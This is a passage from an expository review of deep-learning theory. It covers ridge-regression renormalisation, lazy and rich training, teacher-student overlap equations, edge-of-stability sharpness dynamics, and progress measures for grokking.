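*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024; published in the Journal of Statistical Mechanics in 2026) explains where κ comes from. The paper studies ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights; the ridge is the strength of the penalty. A finite sample gives a noisy estimate of how the inputs vary. In high dimensions, this noise mostly acts by replacing the researcher's chosen ridge with a larger one, κ. Physicists call this replacement renormalisation. The ratio of the two ridges also determines how much larger the test error is than the training error. If κ is twice the chosen ridge (in the same units), the test error is about four times the training error.

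Even this simple model reproduces double descent. With 1,000 equally variable inputs, a target of size 1, noise of variance 0.1 and no ridge, the formula gives a test error of 0.7 with 500 examples, 1.1 with 900 and about 5 with 980, but only 0.2 with 2,000. The error rises sharply as the number of examples approaches the number of weights, then falls once there are more examples than weights. In Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*, Zavatone-Veth suggests using ridge regression as a baseline, to separate what to expect of almost any large model from what depends on the details. On that view, we can learn little about neural networks in particular from double descent alone.

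### Lazy and rich training

These predictions depend on the kernel keeping its initial value, as it does in lazy training, where the weights move so little that the gradients ∇f hardly change. In rich training the representations change and the kernel changes with them, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the outcome.

Multiplying a network's output by a constant can determine whether its weights barely move or travel far during training. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others, training a network of 200 ReLU neurons to copy a network with three. With a multiplier of 30, small changes in the weights were enough to correct the output, so the loss dropped while the weights barely moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights had to move much further, and they gathered around the directions of the three neurons being copied.

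Width has a similar effect. As the network widens toward infinite width, training becomes lazy if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, but stays rich if they shrink in proportion to 1/width. The rules for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones rely on this fact. Depth and data also matter. *Gibbs Measures from Deep Shaped Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) considers networks of depth L and width N that learn from P examples by Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible values of the weights by how well they fit the examples. These networks match a fixed kernel when LP/N is close to zero, and at larger values the data reshapes the kernel.

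Lazy theory tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. Suppose a target depends on the square of one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input. A kernel with no preferred direction gives all of the roughly 500,000 possible quadratic components the same eigenvalue, so it can learn one well only by learning them all. This takes about half a million examples, because the shares of each component that the kernel learns must add up to the number of examples. A rich network can find the relevant direction and concentrate on it, so it may need far fewer.

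The lazy picture may still be useful in some cases. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is nearly linear in the weights. But a theorist has to check this for each case, for example by measuring how much the kernel changes during training.

### Students and teachers

To describe rich training, theorists need numbers that track the representations as they change. One way to get them is to train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Theorists can then compare the student's weights with the teacher's. David Saad and Sara Solla used this set-up in 1995 in *On-line learning in soft committee machines*. Their networks add up the activations of a few hidden neurons, and the student is trained on each random Gaussian input only once.

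Write wᵢ for the weights of the student's i-th neuron and w*ₙ for those of the teacher's n-th neuron. The order parameters are their overlaps:

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ (student with student)

Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · w*ₙ (student with teacher)

Tₙₘ = w*ₙ · w*ₘ (teacher with teacher)

If both networks have three neurons and 1,000 inputs, the student has 3,000 weights, but only fifteen overlaps change during training, six in Q and nine in R.

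The test error follows from the overlaps in two steps. First, the outputs depend on an input x only through the weighted sums wᵢ · x and w*ₙ · x. Second, if the entries of x are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, these sums are also Gaussian, and their variances and covariances are exactly the overlaps. Any average over inputs, including the average squared error, must therefore be a function of Q, R and T. For one linear neuron in each network it is Q − 2R + T. For one neuron with the S-shaped function erf(u/√2), and with Q = T = 1, it is

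test error = 2/3 − (4/π) arcsin(R/2)

This gives 0.67 when the student's weights are at right angles to the teacher's, 0.34 at R = 0.5, 0.07 at R = 0.9, and zero when the two match.

The overlaps also determine how they change during training. A training step on a new example changes them by an amount that depends on the same weighted sums, and in high dimensions the randomness of single examples averages out. Saad and Solla used this to derive differential equations for the overlaps. In their solutions, the student's neurons can stay almost equally aligned with all the teacher's neurons for a long time, while the test error plateaus. Then each student neuron specialises in one teacher neuron, and the error falls.

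In 2022, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath gave general conditions under which a few summary numbers suffice to describe stochastic gradient descent. The main requirement is that, as the dimension grows, the average change in these numbers approaches a function of the numbers alone. Their random fluctuations must either vanish or have a size that depends only on the same numbers.

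The equation for the summaries depends on the learning rate. A step with learning rate η and gradient g changes the squared length of a weight vector w by −2η w · g + η²|g|². In d dimensions, |g|² is typically of order d. When η is much smaller than 1/d, the last term is negligible and the summaries follow the smooth path of gradient descent on the average loss. When η is of order 1/d, both terms matter, and the summaries can end up somewhere else. An equation derived for smaller steps can therefore be wrong even if the list of summaries is complete.

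### A student as large as its data

Saad and Solla's networks have only a few neurons, which limits what they can represent. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025; published in Physical Review X in July 2026) treats networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The number of examples grows as d², so it stays comparable to the number of weights. Earlier solvable models of wide networks usually had fixed representations, linear neurons or far less data.

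With so many neurons, a full table of overlaps would be enormous. Barbier and colleagues reduce it for one hidden layer by splitting the teacher's function into a linear, a quadratic and a higher-order part. The student learns the linear part completely from this much data. One number, R₂, measures how well it matches the quadratic part. A function Q(v) gives the overlap between student and teacher neurons whose output weight is v. Apart from unavoidable noise, the test error is

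(μ₂²/2)(R_max − R₂) + average over v of v²[g(1) − g(Q(v))]

where μ₂ is the strength of the quadratic part in the neurons' nonlinear function, R_max is the value of R₂ for a perfect match, and g collects the higher-order parts.

Barbier and colleagues then calculate R₂ and Q(v) for a student that makes the best possible use of its data. With little data, Q(v) is zero and the student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Above a critical amount of data, individual neurons start to align with the teacher's, beginning with those with the largest output weights. A tanh network has no quadratic part to learn, so its error stays flat until the critical amount is reached and then drops. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer has to specialise before the second can.

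Ordinary training may not find this best solution. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, quickly reached a plateau, and the number of steps needed to leave it grew exponentially with d. The theory still helped to describe the plateau. For ReLU networks, the error there was twice the value predicted for an optimal student without specialised neurons. When the student had five times as many neurons as the teacher, the error was only about 1.2 times the predicted value, which matches the theory's result for averaging the outputs of five separate students.

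The solution describes finished networks and has no equation for how the overlaps change during training. It therefore identifies numbers that determine the test error but, unlike Saad and Solla's analysis, does not identify a closed set of numbers, whose current values determine their later ones. Skerk, one of the authors, told Foffano in *How AI Learns* that they had studied "the best performance a network can achieve on a very specific task" and next plan to find out whether practical training algorithms can reach it.

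### From solved models to real networks

Barbier and colleagues tested their theory on real inputs, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. It predicted the error well except when data was scarce, perhaps because a few directions in the images vary far more than the rest. The target outputs came from a random teacher network rather than human labels, so the experiment supports the simplified treatment of the inputs but doesn't show whether the same order parameters would suffice for recognising digits.

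Most real tasks have no teacher whose weights can be compared with the student's. The theory offers a possible substitute. If students are optimal and have the same design as the teacher, two students trained independently on the same data overlap with each other as much as each overlaps with the teacher. Researchers could measure the overlap between two real networks after matching up their neurons. Outside the ideal case, though, two networks could overlap closely because they make the same mistake.

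Solvable models also simplify the architecture and the data. Language models use attention as well as layers of neurons, and their text is nothing like independent Gaussian numbers. Each solution relies on such simplifications to eliminate the other variables, so it can't show that those variables stay irrelevant when the simplifications are removed. A good match between predicted and measured loss curves would not settle this either, since different sets of numbers can produce the same curve.

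A more direct test is to find networks that agree on the proposed numbers but differ in other ways, continue training them under the same conditions, and check whether the numbers still agree. Truong tried something close to this and failed to match checkpoints from different runs, but the measurements did not come from a solved model. The result therefore does not show whether mode strengths or overlaps would pass this test. Those would need to be tested the same way in realistic networks.

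## Controlled experiments on the curvature of the loss

Unlike mode strengths and overlaps, which came from solving equations, sharpness was studied experimentally first. Researchers measuring it in ordinary networks noticed that it kept settling at a value they could calculate in advance, and only later worked out why. Part of its behaviour is still unexplained.

### When a learning rate is too large

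Each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian gradually turns the vector towards the direction of strongest curvature, so sharpness can be estimated without writing out the matrix.

Curvature limits how large a training step can safely be. Take a loss with one weight, L(x) = ½ax², which has its minimum at zero and curvature a everywhere. The gradient is ax, so gradient descent gives

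x ← (1 − ηa)x

With a learning rate of η = 0.02 and a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the error by −0.8. The weight jumps past the minimum but lands closer to it, and after ten steps only about a tenth of the error remains. With a curvature of 110 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times as large as at the start. The size of the error stays constant when the factor is −1, which happens at a curvature of 2/η, or 100 in this case.

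On a quadratic loss with many weights, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector direction. Suppose the curvature is 110 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.02, the error along the gentle direction shrinks by 2% per step, while the error along the steep one grows by 20%. A single steep direction can therefore make training diverge, so the textbook advice is to keep the sharpness below 2/η.

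### Sharpness rises, then stops

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that networks do not stay below this limit. They calculated each gradient over the whole training set and kept the learning rate constant. Hardly anyone trains networks this way, but it removes mini-batch noise, so any fluctuation in the loss must come from the steps themselves.

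Cohen and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons to classify 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The learning rate was 2/600, so the limit on the sharpness was 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training but never reached 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With a learning rate of 0.01 the limit was 200, and the sharpness reached it. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. It then began to fall again, though unevenly, whereas on a true quadratic it would have diverged. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training, a regime called the edge of stability.

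The pattern recurred in eleven small networks with different kinds of layers and nonlinear functions, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. It also appeared in a small language model, in deep linear networks, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of these classifiers, VGG, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were close to infinitely small. Following the textbook advice to stay under the limit for the whole run would have required a learning rate below 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about fifty times fewer.

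Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, provided a harder test. On a quadratic loss, it raises the limit on sharpness to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 190 instead of 100 when β = 0.9 and η = 0.02. With Nesterov momentum, a variant, the limit is (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 68. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off at the limit for whichever rule they used, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

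The pattern had exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually fell near the end of training, as the network's predictions became more confident. It rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With mini-batches, it did not reliably settle at any value, and no formula gave its level. Parts of the pattern were known before 2021, and Jastrzębski and others had conjectured much of it in 2020 from experiments with mini-batches, where it is harder to see.

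Cohen and colleagues tested whether the sharpness had plateaued at 2/η simply because the network had finished sharpening. They trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

### Why training does not blow up

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't explain how a network recovers from growing swings. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term of the approximation, which contains the third derivatives of the loss and describes how the curvature changes as the weights move. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. In the simplest version of their analysis,

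x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which moving down the gradient of the loss L raises the sharpness S, and β is the squared length of ∇S.

When the weights swing from one side of a valley to the other, the pulls towards the middle have opposite signs and cancel over two steps. The third-derivative part of the gradient depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides and keeps pushing the weights towards lower sharpness.

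For example, let η = 0.02, α = 50 and β = 10,000. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by 1 per step. At a sharpness of 110, the swings grow by 20% per step. When x reaches 0.2, the sharpness falls by 3 per step. Once it drops below 100, the swings shrink, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. The two effects balance at x = √(2α/β) = 0.1 and a sharpness of 100, the limit. Damian and colleagues call this mechanism self-stabilisation and compare it to the Lotka–Volterra equations, with the swings as the predator.

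A similar mechanism limits the sharpness of the one-mode linear network from the previous section, which has strengths p and q in its two layers. With loss ½(s − pq)², the sharpness once the network has learned the mode is p² + q², which equals √(D² + 4s²), where D = p² − q². If s = 4 and D = 20, the sharpness is about 21.5. A learning rate of 0.1 sets the stability limit at 20, so the weights can't settle at this solution. They oscillate around it, which keeps s − pq away from zero, so each finite step shrinks D a little. The weights can settle only after D has fallen below about 18.3.

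In simple problems of this kind, the curvature often ends up well below 2/η, whereas in neural networks it ends up just below 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function for which the curvature also ends up close to 2/η, and proved why this happens from a large range of starting points.

Damian and colleagues tested a version of their equations whose coefficients change during training. They used two small image classifiers and a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) that judged the sentiment of short texts. The predictions closely followed the loss and the sharpness through each cycle. But the analysis covers only one unstable direction at a time. In practice, several directions reach the limit one after another, and the behaviour becomes much more erratic. Some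 runs, particularly with a logistic loss (a relative of cross-entropy), also needed a more general version of the equations because the fourth derivatives were too large to ignore.

### Central flows

Two years later, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow each swing. They averaged over the swings and asked where the weights go in the long run. The average of x is zero, but the average of x², written σ², is not, and it leaves a lasting push towards lower sharpness. With one unstable direction, the smoothed path of the weights obeys

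dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

where t counts training steps. They call this path the central flow. The second line gives the only value of σ² that holds the sharpness at 2/η. It is the square of the balance point in the example above, so there it would be 0.01. Below the limit σ² is zero, and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When several directions are unstable, a matrix takes the place of σ².

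This theory therefore assumes the plateau, based on the experiments of 2021. It then predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings, and the smoothed training loss, which is higher than the loss on the central flow by σ²/η, or 0.5 in the example.

Cohen and colleagues compared these predictions with real training runs of six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a newer design for sequences. In one run of an image transformer, the first direction reached the limit around step 2,900 and another around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted steadily away. Later, three directions were unstable at once. The swings looked erratic, but their variance in each direction matched the prediction.

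The theory also explains why the loss curve is jagged. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss can only fall along the central flow, but the measured loss also includes the contribution of the swings. A run whose loss rises for fifty steps may therefore still be making steady progress.

This is an unusually detailed success for a theory of realistic architectures, but the theory doesn't reduce training to a few numbers whose changes depend only on their current values, as solvable models do. Calculating ∇L and ∇S at each moment requires every weight and the full dataset. It also takes far more compute than the training run itself, because the steepest directions and the third derivatives must be re-estimated repeatedly, so the experiments used small networks and datasets.

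The theory becomes less accurate at larger learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU. It is often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, which Cohen and colleagues can't fully explain. The derivation is informal, and the theory doesn't yet cover mini-batches or momentum. Language models are normally trained with cross-entropy, mini-batches and momentum. Cohen and colleagues expect network size alone to make no difference, because the edge of stability looks much the same in small and large networks, but checking this would take too much computation.

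### Mini-batches need another kind of sharpness

With mini-batches, ordinary sharpness levels off below 2/η if it levels off at all, and smaller batches make it settle lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that it is the wrong quantity to watch. Each step uses the gradient of one batch, and the curvature that matters for the step is that of the same batch's loss, in the direction of the step. Writing g for the gradient of a batch and H for its Hessian, they define

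batch sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of |g|²

with both averages over random batches. In their experiments on image classifiers, this number rose and then hovered around 2/η whatever the batch size.

They also raised the learning rate or shrank the batches partway through training. Either change produced a sudden spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled near the limit again. Ordinary sharpness had been below both the old limit and the new one, so if it had been restraining training, neither change should have had this effect.

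A number near 2/η is weak evidence without such an intervention. Andreyev and Beneventano show this with another ratio, which uses the Hessian of the full loss and divides by the squared length of the full gradient. This ratio is about 2/η whenever the weights jitter, even on a fixed quadratic, whose curvature can't change. In real networks it stayed near 2/η for almost all of training, but when they changed the settings before batch sharpness had reached the limit, no spike followed.

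Adding random Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients did not reproduce the lower plateau of ordinary sharpness, but adding noise that kept the structure of mini-batches did. This suggests that the differences in curvature between batches matter.

The support for batch sharpness is good but less clear than the support for the original rule. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs at three batch sizes with a limit of 200, in which batch sharpness was near the limit. At the smallest batch size, 100 examples, however, ordinary sharpness was closer to the limit, at about 200, than batch sharpness, at about 183. Ordinary sharpness was still lower than in full-batch training, where it was about 208.

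The definition of sharpness is also not fully settled. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) lists its successive versions and defines batch sharpness as the average of the ratio gᵀHg/|g|², not as a ratio of averages. If one batch has a squared gradient length of 1 and a curvature of 100 along its gradient, and another has values of 9 and 200, the ratio of averages is 190 but the average ratio is 150. Anyone comparing measurements from different papers would have to check which version each one used.

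Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classification, mostly with constant learning rates, and did not study Adam or momentum. They also have no formula for the level at which ordinary sharpness settles. That level depends on the history of the run, and they found no simple power law linking it to batch size.

### Adam and language models

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp (Adam without momentum) give each weight its own step size by dividing each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. A direction may then have high curvature without destabilising training, because the steps along it are small. The relevant quantity is preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling it to account for these step sizes. If the rescaling includes the learning rate, the stability limit is 2.

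Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for RMSProp and for a simplified version that uses one step size for all the weights. In full-batch runs, the ordinary eigenvalues moved freely while the rescaled eigenvalue stayed near 2. The swings limit the rescaled eigenvalue in two ways. They push the weights towards lower curvature, as before, and they also enlarge the gradients, which makes the optimiser take smaller steps.

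A central flow also allows an experiment that nobody can do on the optimiser itself. Cohen and colleagues deleted the push towards lower curvature from the equations and kept the rest. Without it, training was faster at first and then slower, because the weights moved into regions of higher curvature, where only small steps were possible. So the side-to-side swings that create this push seem wasteful but speed up training later in the run.

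Sharpness is hard to measure in large language models because estimating it can take hundreds of multiplications by the Hessian, and some of the fast software for training these models can't do them. Most studies therefore stopped at around 10 million weights. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a measure that takes less computation, called critical sharpness. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would increase the loss.

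The search doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss changes from falling to rising, then narrows down the rate at which this change occurs. It usually needs five or six forward passes, which run examples through the network without calculating gradients.

Critical sharpness takes less compute to measure than ordinary sharpness, but it is a different quantity. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can therefore rise because the gradient turns towards a direction of high curvature, even if the curvature itself stays the same. In a small network trained on full batches, ordinary sharpness climbed gradually, while critical sharpness hardly moved for a while and then jumped to the limit.

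Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures in small language models trained with Adam. For Adam with the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38/η. As the learning rate rose during warm-up, stayed constant and then fell, preconditioned sharpness fell, stayed level and then rose again. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level.

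In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness dropped quickly early on, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of training and through a shorter second stage. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of practical size. The learning rate was falling for almost all of that increase, which raised the stability limit, so the edge of stability would predict this result. But nobody changed the learning rate schedule to test whether critical sharpness would change with it, and part of the rise could reflect a change in the direction of the updates.

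The measure may already be useful for choosing training data. When a finished model goes on to train on mathematics, it tends to get worse at other things unless the new data includes some of its original training text. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a step on each mixture could be before it raised the loss on various other tasks. A mixture with about 70% original text allowed the largest step without harming any of them. In training runs of a billion tokens, about 60% gave the best compromise between a mathematics test and a test of general knowledge. This is only one model, but the 70% estimate needed no training runs and was close to the 60% they found by training.

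For momentum and preconditioning, the new sharpness limits follow from the same algebra as 2/η and leave nothing to adjust, so it would be unfair to suspect that sharpness was redefined to rescue the theory. Batch sharpness involved more choice. Andreyev and Beneventano also considered the largest eigenvalue of each batch's own Hessian, but rejected it partly because it settled slightly above 2/η, at a level that varied with batch size. Since agreement with 2/η helped decide which measure they kept, their interventions are stronger evidence for batch sharpness than that agreement is.

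### When sharpness rises at all

In September 2026, Lee and Lee examined what happens before a network reaches the edge. They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights, using ten update rules, mostly forms of momentum, and learning rates spanning seven orders of magnitude. Each run took 200,000 steps with large mini-batches.

Standard momentum of 0.9 eventually makes steps ten times as long when the gradient is constant. Lee and Lee therefore multiplied each learning rate by the corresponding factor. They plotted final sharpness against this effective learning rate, and the results from all ten rules fell almost exactly on one curve, except at the high end.

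At the lowest effective learning rates, the network's sharpness ended lower than it started. In the middle range, progressive sharpening set in and the loss fell much faster. At the highest rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate and also depended on the update rule. Standard and Nesterov momentum gave nearly the same results until they reached their separate sharpness limits. If the learning rate was high enough to put the limit below the initial sharpness, the sharpness never rose above its starting value. Two other architectures had the same three ranges, but their curves had different shapes.

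So the rise seems to depend on the network and its task, while the update rule determines where it stops. The boundary between the low and middle ranges is less fundamental, because all the runs had the same number of steps and those with tiny learning rates did not get far. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against distance covered (steps multiplied by effective learning rate), the slow runs followed nearly the same path. Much of the low range may therefore consist of runs that stopped during the initial dip.

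Lee and Lee call the shared curve a material property of the network. The name fits, but it doesn't explain why the curve goes up.

If the two strengths in the one-mode network start out equal and tiny, the sharpness starts at s, falls to s/2 when the mode is half learned, and ends at 2s. For s = 4, these values are 4, 2 and 8. As the weights in one layer grow, a small change in the other layer has a larger effect on the output, so the loss curves more strongly. With D = 20 and the same s, the larger strength hardly changes, and the sharpness rises only from 20.8 to 21.5. This agrees with the finding that very wide networks, whose training can be lazy, sharpen little.

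Li and others proved that sharpening occurs in a two-layer network, using the size of the output weights as a stand-in for sharpness. No such proof exists for realistic architectures. Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive, and the central flow takes the rise in sharpness as given.

### What the interventions establish

When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate at step 6,000, the weights, the data and the loss were the same just before and after the cut, so the change that followed must have come from the learning rate. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of separate runs, and it rules out the idea that the network could not sharpen any further.

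This experiment doesn't identify the mechanism, because any mechanism that limited sharpness according to the learning rate would have given the same result. An older experiment, by Jastrzębski and others in 2019, comes closer. They trained networks with mini-batches but removed the part of each step that lay along the direction of greatest curvature. According to Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness then rose more than usual. Self-stabilisation predicts this, because removing that part of the step prevents the swings that would otherwise reduce the sharpness.

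None of these experiments changes sharpness alone. On the central flow, a higher learning rate speeds up training and also shrinks the region that the weights can occupy, so if two runs with different learning rates produce different networks, the difference in sharpness may not be the cause. Whether flatter networks do better on new data is a separate question, which is difficult to answer because rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing what the network computes.

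## Experiments on sudden changes during training

Sharpness can rise for thousands of steps while the loss curve looks unremarkable. In grokking, a more extreme case, test performance jumps long after the network has fitted its training examples. Researchers have looked for observables that change between the fit and the jump. They also disagree about whether such jumps happen in the network or result from how people measure it.

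### The delay in grokking

Power and others first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but it took about 10,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set, to do nearly as well on the test pairs. The delay disappeared when there was enough training data. The network never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights.

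Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the weight norm, which is the length of the vector of all the weights. They trained networks while holding the norm at different values. The training loss was near zero at any norm above a certain size, but the test loss was low only around a particular norm, w_c. A network that starts with a larger norm, w₀, soon finds a solution that fits the training examples. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If its strength is γ, the norm shrinks as

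w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt)

and reaches w_c after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

The delay is therefore inversely proportional to the weight decay. If w₀ is twice w_c, the delay is 0.69/γ, and halving γ doubles it.

Liu and colleagues checked this on a student network trained on 100 of a teacher network's outputs, with initial weights twice the usual size. As they varied the weight decay from 0.03 to 1, the number of steps needed to fit the training examples stayed the same, while the number needed for the test examples was inversely proportional to the weight decay. In *Physics of AI*, Liu credits the discovery to insisting on numerical agreement when a matching trend might have been enough. Using the same explanation, the team produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images, and nearly removed it from an arithmetic task by keeping the weight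 norm small.

They did not measure the relation on modular arithmetic, but Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) did in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, as part of a set of 293 training runs. The inverse relation fitted the delays well (R² = 0.97). Few studies of sudden changes offer forecasts, but Truong and colleagues could roughly forecast the delay as soon as a network had memorised its training data, with an average error of 34.6%.

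The relation has better support than the explanation. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.1% per epoch, or about 3,000-fold over 8,000 epochs. The network kept fitting its training examples, which it could not have done with weights that small, so the gradient must have counteracted the decay.

A later experiment by the group that did the 293 runs also counts against a critical norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which unconstrained networks grok. The networks generalised at every tested norm within 15% of that value, but raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they took to do so. Rescaling only once had little effect, because training soon restored the old norm. The result applies to networks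 without layer normalisation, a common component that makes the overall size of the weights matter less. The paper also lists earlier experiments in which other networks grokked while their norm was rising.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The weight norm is a crude summary, and it does not reveal what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It turns each input a into waves, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, and combines the waves of the two inputs into waves of their sum. Its score for a candidate answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of

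cos(w_k(a + b − c))

over five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer every cosine is 1. For an answer that is too high by 8, the cosine at k = 14 is still 0.998, but at k = 35 it is −0.99, so the frequencies together single out the right answer.

They used this discovery to define two new observables. Both use a Fourier transform to write the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves of a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if those waves alone give the right answers. Excluded loss removes only those waves and measures the loss on the training pairs. It is low if the network can still answer them without the algorithm, presumably from memory.

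| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, the ordinary losses hardly moved while the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the algorithm. Test performance did jump, but only later, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

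Researchers could not have computed these two losses during the network's first training run, because they require the algorithm and the key frequencies, which came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the test loss would drop. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the method from addition to networks that learn the operations of other mathematical groups, where restricted loss also began to fall before the network generalised.

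On a simpler task, restricted loss gave almost no advance warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to classify whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). After a plateau of thousands of epochs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss.

Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and measured how much sooner or later the network generalised. In one run, these temporary changes had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. After that, the larger the increase, the sooner the network generalised, and larger decreases delayed it more. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a slowly shrinking norm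 doesn't explain the delay before generalisation on this task.

So the network's response to weight decay changed while the more obvious observables barely did. This can't yet serve as an early warning, because measuring the response requires training each disturbed copy until it generalises, and that single run needed 3,310 copies. Lin and Wang also selected runs with a clear plateau for this task, though they found a similar pattern on modular addition without selecting seeds.

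### Splitting the loss

Language models learn many things at once, and an average can hide sudden changes that occur at different times. The linear network described earlier learned its two modes in separate steps. With hundreds of modes, the steps would blur into a smooth curve.

Measuring a single ability can reveal a sudden change that barely shows in the ordinary loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an example from Olsson and others (2022). They subtracted a model's loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th, to see how much the model gained from the extra context. This difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the ordinary loss had only a small bump. In the same period, the model formed induction heads, which are attention heads that look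 back to an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation.

Olsson and others had to know which ability to look for, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for sudden changes without choosing an ability first. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers, recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output tokens, and grouped tokens with similar loss curves. This separated the digits of the answer, such as hundreds and thousands, but it did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since at most about half the tokens in any group involved a carry. No group had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

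They then split each token's loss a second time, by direction in weight space. If a step moves the weights by Δθ, the part of the change in loss on example x that belongs to a direction b is roughly

(b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. They used directions in which the average loss curved strongly, adding a new one every 200 steps, and discarded those along which the average loss did not fall over the run. With this second split, one group consisted of 97% carries, and 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000. Biderman and colleagues summarise the finding as breakthroughs that appear when one splits the loss by type of example. In this experiment, that split was not enough without the second one.

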